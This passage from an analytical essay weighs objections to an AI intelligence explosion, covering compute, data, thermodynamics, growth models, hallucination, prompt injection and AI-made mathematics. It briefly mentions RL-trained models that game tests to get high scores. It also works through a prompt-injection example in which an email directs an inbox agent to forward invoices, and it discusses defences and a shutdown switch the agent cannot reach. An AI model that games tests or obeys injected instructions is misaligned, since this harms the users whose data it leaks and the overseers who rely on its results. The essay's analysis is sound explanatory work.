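Over the same thirteen months, the largest data centre's computing capacity grew about three and a half times, from the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 690,000, according to Epoch AI. Hours of work and numbers of chips aren't comparable units, so the ratio between the two growth rates means little. But the improvement did not require Aschenbrenner's giant clusters. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, not counting the experiments that precede a run.

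Better algorithms account for part of the improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency so that it doubles when engineers need half as much computing to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, engineers cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700. By that simple measure, efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Other estimates range from 1.5 a year for small models to 10 for everything that goes into a modern one, and a common figure for pre-training is 3.

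If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it has risen about fourteenfold since June 2024. A one-gigawatt site could now do what would have taken 14 gigawatts with the algorithms of that month, even without better chips. This doesn't make Aschenbrenner's forecast right, because he expected both the better algorithms and the 10 gigawatts. Estimates of the rate also vary, and at 1.5 times a year the gain would be less than threefold.

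The improvement has also been very expensive. Quartz reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $224 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and gives a projection of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Much of this money buys chips and buildings, so better algorithms can't explain all the progress.

Algorithms may also improve partly because computers do. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pre-training efficiency has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If the new methods mainly help large models, a shortage of power would slow progress in algorithms as well. The energy objection would then be considerably stronger than it is in Hossenfelder's essay.

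### Learning without more human text

Hossenfelder also objected that companies had used up most of the text online, and that better algorithms can't extract knowledge nobody has written down. Companies have responded by training models on synthetic data, which are examples that a program produces.

Hossenfelder is right about some kinds of training on AI output. In the simplest case, a strong model writes explanations and a weaker model trains on them. The weaker model improves, but it learns only what the strong one could already produce. When a model trains on its own unfiltered output for several generations, it tends to get worse, because rare facts drop out and mistakes accumulate.

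The result is different when something can check the output. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences. Next time perhaps four attempts in eight will pass, and the engineers can move on to harder problems. The new information came from running the tests, so nobody had to write a solution for the model to learn from.

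If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so it has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. The model learns to pass the tests, which doesn't always require solving the problem. This kind of training produces the models Christiano worries about, which cheat for high scores.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, from only the rules and games against itself, and went on to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a sense everything it learned was already contained in the rules. Physicists are familiar with this from weather forecasting, where the equations that govern the atmosphere fit on a page but it takes a supercomputer to calculate tomorrow's weather from them. A computer can't learn facts that aren't in its data, as Hossenfelder says, but it can work out consequences that no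 one has worked out before.

Some facts do have to come from observing the world. Reasoning alone can't establish how a new drug affects the liver after five years of use. Researchers have to give it to patients and wait, and a brilliant analyst can only help them choose a better drug or design a better trial. Robots have a similar problem with objects they have never touched. In many jobs, such as running a school, people disagree about what counts as success, so a program has no reliable measure to check its work against.

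Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish between narrow abilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Progress on narrow abilities could accelerate while a lack of data slows progress on broad ones. So even if Hossenfelder is right that robots will take decades, she could be wrong about an intelligence explosion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more general reply in *But won't we run out of data*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people learn from far less data than language models do, so it must be possible for a mind to do so, and a shortage of data would delay AI companies only until somebody invented a more efficient method. Such learning is possible, but the comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because a newborn's brain also carries the results of hundreds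 of millions of years of evolution. The argument is weakest in treating the delay as minor, since the invention could take two years or forty.

### What thermodynamics allows

Osborne's objection is about physical law, which would be more serious than any delay. The relevant law goes back to the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit of memory can be 0 or 1. Erasing it leaves the memory in one fixed state whichever it was before, which lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must receive at least this much heat:

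*E* = *kT* ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Present computers use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. The original Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts and could perform 1.98 × 10²⁰ operations a second, according to Pilz and colleagues. That works out to 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, about 500 million times the minimum for erasing a single bit. This comparison overstates the gap, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes many small steps and erases many bits. But even if we allow a thousand erased bits per operation, Colossus used about 500,000 times the minimum.

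The energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, engineers would need about 45 years to close a 500,000-fold gap. They will probably meet other obstacles much sooner, such as leaking current and the energy it takes to move data between chips. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle compute without erasing anything, though nobody has built a practical machine of this kind.

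The human brain runs on 20 watts, which shows that thermodynamics allows human-level thinking on very little power. The 300 megawatts that Colossus needed would power 15 million brains. Yudkowsky and Soares use 100 watts on their website because they count the whole body, which doesn't change the argument.

We can also use Landauer's limit to estimate the most computing a brain could do. At body temperature, 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If we assume that each operation erases a thousand bits, Colossus was erasing about 30 times as many. That assumption is crude, and a brain may do useful work without erasing anything. Still, the estimate suggests that computers are more likely to lack the right way to organise their computing than to lack raw computing power.

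The human brain proves only that human-level intelligence is possible, but Tegmark's point that nothing in physics makes the brain the best possible arrangement is easy to support. Signals in a wire travel more than a million times faster than nerve signals, which reach about 100 metres a second at best. The birth canal limits the size of a human skull, and data centres have no such limit. Ten thousand minds as efficient as ours would need only 200 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the power Colossus used.

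None of this shows whether engineers will work out how to build such a machine, or how long that would take. People had watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Osborne could still be right that runaway AI won't happen, but he needs an argument about engineering or economics, because the thermodynamic limits are far too loose to rule it out.

### When improvement speeds up improvement

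An intelligence explosion depends on how strongly each improvement in AI helps with the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from a simple equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

Here *A* is the ability of the AI system, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves, and *k* is a constant. If the exponent *r* is 1, doubling the system's ability doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, doubling its ability more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

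Small differences in *r* have large effects. The following table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a year.

| *r* | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the previous one | About 75 years |
| 1 | Same as the previous one | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter than the previous one | About 3.3 years |
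| 2 | Half the previous one | Just under 2 years |

To see what *r* might be, economists use a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, more researchers make more discoveries, but they get in one another's way, so output rises with the number of researchers to the power λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and a number β measures how quickly. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down. But if AI systems do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Ord shows that the exponent then becomes

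*r* = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the gain from having more AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

This result matters for Hossenfelder's argument because it holds even when the amount of computing is fixed. An energy shortage would prevent an explosion only if research required more and more computing.

When *r* is greater than 1, the equation predicts infinite ability on a definite date. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case. If Osborne means this, he is right, because nothing physical becomes infinite. But Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite ability. Advocates of such models think only that the curve may fit for a while before growth reaches some limit, and a system could become enormously more capable in that time. Cunningham and colleagues have a more useful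 term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for ability that grows ever faster with no increase in human researchers, computing or other outside inputs.

### What could stop the acceleration

Ord points out that most models leave out a limit, the time each round of self-improvement takes. An AI system has to design, test and train its successor before the successor can start work on the next one. However large each improvement is, ability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of each round shrinks rapidly towards zero.

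In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, a factor of 100,000 or more, into a year or less. If each new generation of AI took three months, each of the year's four generations would have to be about 18 times as efficient as the one before. At the recent rate of threefold a year, the gain over three months is about 1.3-fold. Researchers can test many ideas on small models instead of training a large one from scratch, so the loop may be much shorter than three months for some improvements, but Aschenbrenner's forecast requires it to be short for nearly all of them.

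Parts of the work that AI can't speed up are another obstacle. Suppose that training a model takes two processes, each using 50 units of computing, and that AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 55. Making that process a hundred times as efficient would still leave a total of 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the easy parts and then stalls on the rest. They think AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, as when engineers make an existing model run faster. It should help less with designing new kinds of model, because testing a design takes a lot of resources.

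Computing for experiments may be the most important bottleneck. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. A million automated researchers would have far more ideas to test but no more chips to test them on. If they can't make up for this by choosing their experiments better, chips, and therefore electricity, would limit the loop. Economists have tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing, but the results are inconclusive. This question deserves more attention than Landauer's limit, because the answer could settle whether Hossenfelder's conclusion is right, even though her argument for it was incomplete.

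### The evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have roughly estimated how strong the loop is. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. From past models, they infer that engineers need about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency to gain one point on the index. They also assume that 1 per cent more research effort yields 1 per cent more efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. On these figures, the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

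They put the actual figure at around 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit programs on their own. The loop is therefore about three-fifths as strong as it would need to be to keep accelerating by itself. Even so, their model implies that if the loop stayed this strong while people and computing kept increasing steadily, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without it.

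The 9 per cent figure is uncertain because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In a METR survey, technical workers put their gain at between 1.4 and 2 times, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold each year instead of threefold, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate exceeds. If efficiency rises only 1.5-fold each year, the threshold is above 40 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration probably isn't happening, but that the loop is getting stronger and they can't rule one out in the near future.

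AI companies certainly use AI for more of their research than they used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing all their own code to copying short snippets from chatbots, and then to using agents that write entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures measure activity, and an eightfold increase in code doesn't mean an eightfold increase in discoveries, especially when code has become so easy to write.

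In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The same month, the writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was and judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat.

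Automation can rise rapidly while the pace of research changes only modestly. Suppose Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same speed as before. A project would then take 74 per cent as long, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. By the same calculation, research would go twice as fast if AI did half the work and ten times as fast if it did 90 per cent, so most of the acceleration would come as automation neared completion.

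## Can language models get past their training data?

AI systems can speed up AI research only if they can solve problems that nobody has solved before. Hossenfelder doubts that language models can do this. Her late-2025 video on the limits of current AI covered hallucination, prompt injection and out-of-distribution generalisation. In the video's description on Video Highlight, she called the obstacles to progress unsolvable, though she seemed to have some hope that hallucination could be fixed. The three flaws have different causes, and engineers have made much more progress on some than on others.

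### Why language models make things up

The OpenAI paper that Hossenfelder discussed is *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues show that pre-training would cause some of these errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The share of items that appear exactly once estimates how often the next item will be new, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. About a fifth of further birthday statements would therefore concern people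 whose birthdays aren't in the text. Pre-training rewards the model for imitating the text, so it learns to state birthdays about as often as people do, and for these people it has one chance in 365 of being right. At least about 20 per cent of the birthdays it states should therefore be wrong.

The general proof compares writing with marking. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them errors picked at random. Use the model as a marker by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Then, approximately,

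error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in marking

The inequality holds when there are many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones misclassifies nearly half of them, so by the inequality it will get nearly all of them wrong when it writes birthdays itself.

This applies to models straight after pre-training. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable in general. They point out that anyone could build a program that never hallucinates by having it look up answers in a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise reply "I don't know".

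The second half of their explanation concerns the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model scores higher by always guessing. Developers who train for high scores on such tests are therefore training their models to guess rather than say they don't know.

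Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, a slip that would lower the threshold to two thirds.) A model that is 60 per cent sure should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should admit that it doesn't know. At 90 per cent it should expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and should answer.

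The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10 per cent chance of getting each of the other 40 right.

| | Always guesses | Admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 64 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 36 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Score without a penalty | 64 | 60 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −44 | 60 |

The proposal works only if a model's confidence is roughly accurate. GPT-4 gives some reason for hope, since its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate after pre-training, though less closely after reinforcement learning. Hossenfelder reported in her video the criticism that customers may still prefer a confident guess to an admission of uncertainty, but that is a commercial problem rather than a fundamental limit on the technology.

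A more pessimistic article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, treats hallucination as fundamental to how language models work. It gives hallucination rates from 2 per cent for short summaries to 50 per cent in fields such as law and health care. The article includes a reference that Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented, and labels it as invented. It recommends checking a model's output against outside sources, which reduces the errors that reach the user even if the model makes as many as before.

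Some errors that look basic are easy to fix. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it kept answering 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, released within weeks of V3 and trained to reason in steps before answering, spells the word out and reliably counts one D. V3's miscount was therefore not proof that language models can't count.

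*Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical framework in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could have produced, and anything else is a hallucination. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even a correct proof of a new theorem, so a model that never hallucinated could never discover anything. Users want a model that can produce new statements and check whether they are true.

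### Commands and data in the same stream

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent with access to their email to summarize their inbox. A message from a stranger contains a line telling the agent to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. The model receives the employee's request and the stranger's line in the same stream of tokens, so either can influence what it does next.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Careless programmers pasted whatever a website visitor typed into a database command, so visitors could insert commands of their own. The fix was to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no such separation. Developers mark which part of the input comes from the user and train the model to obey only that part, but the model learns this from examples, and nothing in its design enforces it. The article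 in ACM Queue makes this point and adds that the training works only as well as the model generalises beyond those examples.

Developers can also write "ignore any instructions in the emails" at the top, but that line is just more text for the model to take into account. In *Make No Mistakes*, a post on the blog 4gravitons, a former particle theorist makes the same criticism of prompts that tell a model to avoid errors. Such a prompt might help by making the model pause and check its work more often, but it can't guarantee anything.

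A defence that usually works is poor security, because attackers can try again. If it stops 99 per cent of attempts and a criminal sends 500 different messages, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded over 90 per cent of the time, although most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

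A better approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit the damage. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues use two models. One plans the work from the user's request and never sees the emails, while the other reads the emails but can't send anything. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and can block, for example, invoices from being sent to an address that came from a stranger's message. The stranger can still corrupt the summary, and the agent is less flexible because it can't change its plan in response to what it reads.

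Both studies date from 2025, and the companies may since have developed better defences that they haven't published. On this evidence, Hossenfelder was right that clearer markers and better instructions don't solve the problem. But prompt injection is a poor argument that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, because intelligent people are also deceived by false instructions, such as a forged email from the boss telling them to transfer money.

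### How to test the claim about new problems

Hossenfelder's more fundamental objection is about out-of-distribution generalisation. She thinks language models can interpolate between their training examples but not extrapolate beyond them. Her complaint that models trained on patterns in words can't think abstractly is much the same.

The distinction is clear on a graph with one axis but much less so for pictures or text. A picture with 1,000 pixels is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 such pictures, and for simplicity suppose that the pixels vary independently. At any one pixel, a new picture is brighter or darker than all the training pictures with probability 2/1,001. The chance that it stays within their range at every pixel is

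(1 − 2/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14

With 10,000 pixels, the chance falls to about two in a billion. The true chance is higher, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other. Still, a program that recognises new photographs has probably gone outside the range of its examples in some direction, and by the strict definition it is extrapolating.

To be meaningfully "beyond the training data", a problem has to differ from the examples in some way that matters. Sceptics must also say in advance which problems would count, because otherwise they can dismiss every success by claiming that the problem was familiar after all. A fair test uses problems whose answers can't be in the training data and checks the answers in a way that doesn't depend on taste. If Hossenfelder's claim is right, models will fail such tests and keep failing them even as they improve.

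Mathematicians ran a similar test in February 2026. The First Proof team set ten problems and withheld the solutions until AI companies and amateurs had submitted their attempts. Scientific American reported that the results exposed the limits of that month's models, but the organisers were surprised by how seriously the companies took the challenge.

### Two tests that models nearly finished

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is an even more direct test. It consists of simple games without instructions. Players have to work out what each move does and what the goal is, so remembering facts is of little use. People can solve all the games.

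At the release, the foundation reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score of any leading model, at 0.37 per cent. When it revised its paper in April, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. These low scores strongly supported the sceptics, but Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, the software that shows the model the game, keeps its notes and sends its moves. For that score, the foundation used a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the fair figure for comparing companies and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The 37-point gap suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of a long game rather than in working out new rules.

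Developers also had six months to prepare for this type of game. The foundation withholds the scored games but publishes samples, so by September the models faced new games of a familiar type. A stricter test would use a kind of puzzle that nobody had announced.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test exhausted.

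These percentages come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Some correct solutions would have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, so the early scores may have been too low. But the corrections can't account for most of the rise. If 42 per cent of the original 50 problems were faulty, a model that solved two or three of the 29 sound ones would have had a true score of about 9 per cent. A more serious caveat is that OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems.

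The two tests make it hard to argue that language models can only fill gaps. They don't show that a model can do research, because someone has already solved every game and problem in them, and the scoring depends on known answers.

### Siegel and the gluons

In 2025, when amateurs were claiming that chatbots had helped them reach the frontier of physics, the astrophysicist Ethan Siegel wrote in Big Think that such conversations about groundbreaking new theories had no merit. He was right about most of them, because a person who can't follow the equations can't tell a discovery from fluent nonsense, and a chatbot that has learned to please its users is a bad judge of their ideas.

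The results are different when the user is an expert. Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* describes how Alex Lupsasca, a prize-winning theorist of black holes, joined OpenAI. He had asked GPT-5 to derive a result from a paper of his that was newer than the model's training data. The model replied that there was no answer. After he gave it an easier textbook problem as a warm-up, it reproduced the full result in eleven minutes.

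His former supervisor, Andrew Strominger of Harvard, then supplied an open problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the chance of a collision from a quantity called the scattering amplitude. They had long believed that one family of these amplitudes is always zero in the simplest approximation. Strominger and his colleagues suspected that there were exceptions, but after a year they had only unwieldy formulas, including a 32-term sum that filled a quarter of a page. ChatGPT found a special case in which the sum becomes simple. In a fresh session, a model found the result again and proved it with a technique the physicists didn't know. The exceptions require a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so the old belief still holds in our spacetime.

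The team next asked ChatGPT to do the same for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Over about a day it produced 110 pages. It often suggested the next calculation, and Lupsasca simply agreed. The graviton calculations needed some techniques that the gluon paper hadn't used. The physicists took three weeks to check the results.

All this is evidence against reading Siegel's verdict broadly, to mean that nothing a chatbot says about new physics can have value. But the story comes from an OpenAI employee, and the physicists who did the checking also wrote the papers. Latent Space also admits that the results look in hindsight like natural extensions of known work and have "a bit of a recombinant flavor".

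The former theorist who writes 4gravitons worked on amplitudes and has less reason to flatter OpenAI. In the late summer of 2026 he wrote that he would start to worry when AI solved one of the big open problems in his old field. Anthropic's researchers read the post and solved one for about $1,000 with Claude Science, a publicly available product. 4gravitons discloses that Anthropic paid him to write about the result, though it had no say over his conclusions. He wasn't greatly impressed, because the calculation followed a known method and another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. But he had wrongly expected the method to need more computing power than academics can afford.

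He thinks AI can now probably solve a problem if the person working on it needs better programming or expertise from another field. He doesn't expect that to settle quantum gravity, where physicists disagree about which unpalatable assumptions to accept. But he also thinks the system could not have done the calculation six months earlier, and he says anyone who believes there is a limit should argue for it.

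Other physicists disagree about how far this will go. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, at a meeting of the American Physical Society in March 2026, predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. He argued that models grow about tenfold each year and people don't. This argument is weak because he measured intelligence by how many adjustable numbers a model has, and a larger model isn't always better. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while the best physicists give a different one. He considers asking good questions a human skill, "at least so far", but both men thought that AI might learn to do it within a decade.

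### What OpenAI published in October 2026

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence against Hossenfelder, because a proof is either valid or it isn't. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reported that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that people substantially improved on its result within weeks. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. Epoch AI, in *About FrontierMath* (2026), calls results like these an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

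On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, all from an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said that a result took, on average, about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, of which OpenAI claims to have solved 63 per cent completely and another 27 per cent in special cases.

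OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims some success on roughly 9 per cent and full solutions to about 6 per cent, far below the 45 per cent in an earlier announcement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. Mathematicians could learn a lot from them about the model's limits, and perhaps whether it fails most often on problems that no existing method comes close to solving.

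About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. This protects very well against hallucination, because the checker rejects false steps however confidently a model asserts them. But Lean checks only the statement someone typed into it, so people still have to confirm that this statement matches the famous problem.

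One of the most striking results has passed that test better than most. The Riemann zeta function governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians have tried since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the function's important zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that none has a real part greater than 7/8. Estimates of the number of primes below *x* would then be off by at most about *x*⁷ᐟ⁸. For *x* = 10⁸⁰, that is around 10⁷⁰, compared with around 10⁴⁰ under the full Riemann hypothesis. According to Leech and colleagues, the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and somebody outside OpenAI has repeated the check. The proof took much more computing than usual. According to the manuscript, the model's contribution was to make two existing methods compatible.

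Other results are less certain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the main argument of one, and the other two relied on that paper. The company revised fourteen others. Errors may affect more of the results. The claimed answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release.

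Experts have looked at only a small part of the AI-written math papers OpenAI released. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven relevant, and just one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain serious mistakes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group about how to publish, but the group hasn't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

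A correct proof can be of limited use if nobody understands it. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, about one of the best-known results, and it called the proof "a serious hallucination". At least one of the two models was therefore badly wrong, and an outsider has no good way to tell which without a formal check.

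A Lean proof can differ from the text beside it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof and the written paper didn't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs.

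OpenAI's work on its next famous problem had more outside checking, but the company was less open about it. Yang–Mills theory underlies the physics of three of the four known forces, and mathematicians wanted to know whether it makes sense without approximations. On 10 November five physicists from outside OpenAI accepted a proof that it does. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, this means they confirmed that a million lines of Lean code address the right problem. The physicists don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not released.

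The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He thinks the unsolved second half, the mass gap, has no such starting point and is probably far off. The mass gap is therefore a test of the sceptics' claim that language models can't get beyond what people have already worked out. If a model solves it without a human research programme to complete, that claim will be very hard to defend.

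### The reply that people still did the important part

Sceptics can accept most of these results and still reply that people chose the problems and verified the answers. The reply fits the gluon paper well. Strominger had the suspicion, his colleagues found the first formulas, and the authors checked the proof. It also fits Yang–Mills and Navier–Stokes, two of the seven problems for which a foundation offered prizes of a million dollars each in 2000. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on Navier–Stokes themselves, went further and alleged that OpenAI had seen their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

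The reply fits the October release less well. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI could have thought of them, because they were too specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI hasn't said whether this is true. It told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat this as unverified until others can try the model.

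Human checking is also a weak objection to the claim that the model found something new, since referees check human mathematicians' proofs without getting credit for the theorems. It is a stronger objection to the claim that models can do research alone. Someone who submits 4,000 problems and gets 372 claimed results needs a way to find the good ones. Where Lean can check the results, the process could run with little human help, but most of science has no comparable tool.

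In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. Even so, the result fits the other evidence that models do best where a program can check their answers, and are much less reliable where they must judge what is worth doing and whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

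The strong form of Hossenfelder's claim is therefore wrong, since language models have solved problems that nobody had solved before, some of them with computer-checked proofs. A weaker version is still plausible, because most documented successes extend or combine methods that people invented, and no one has yet shown a model creating a new field or overturning an accepted theory. But the same is true of most working scientists, and an intelligence explosion might need only many competent researchers.

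### What each flaw means for safety

Prompt injection is plainly a reason to worry about AI, although people often cite it and these other flaws as reasons not to. An agent that can't reliably tell its owner's commands from a stranger's text may follow the stranger's instructions using the owner's passwords and permissions, so the more the agent can do, the more the stranger gains. The flaw also undermines the developers' control, because a command to stop reaches the model through the same channel as everything else. They would need a switch outside the model that the agent can't reach.

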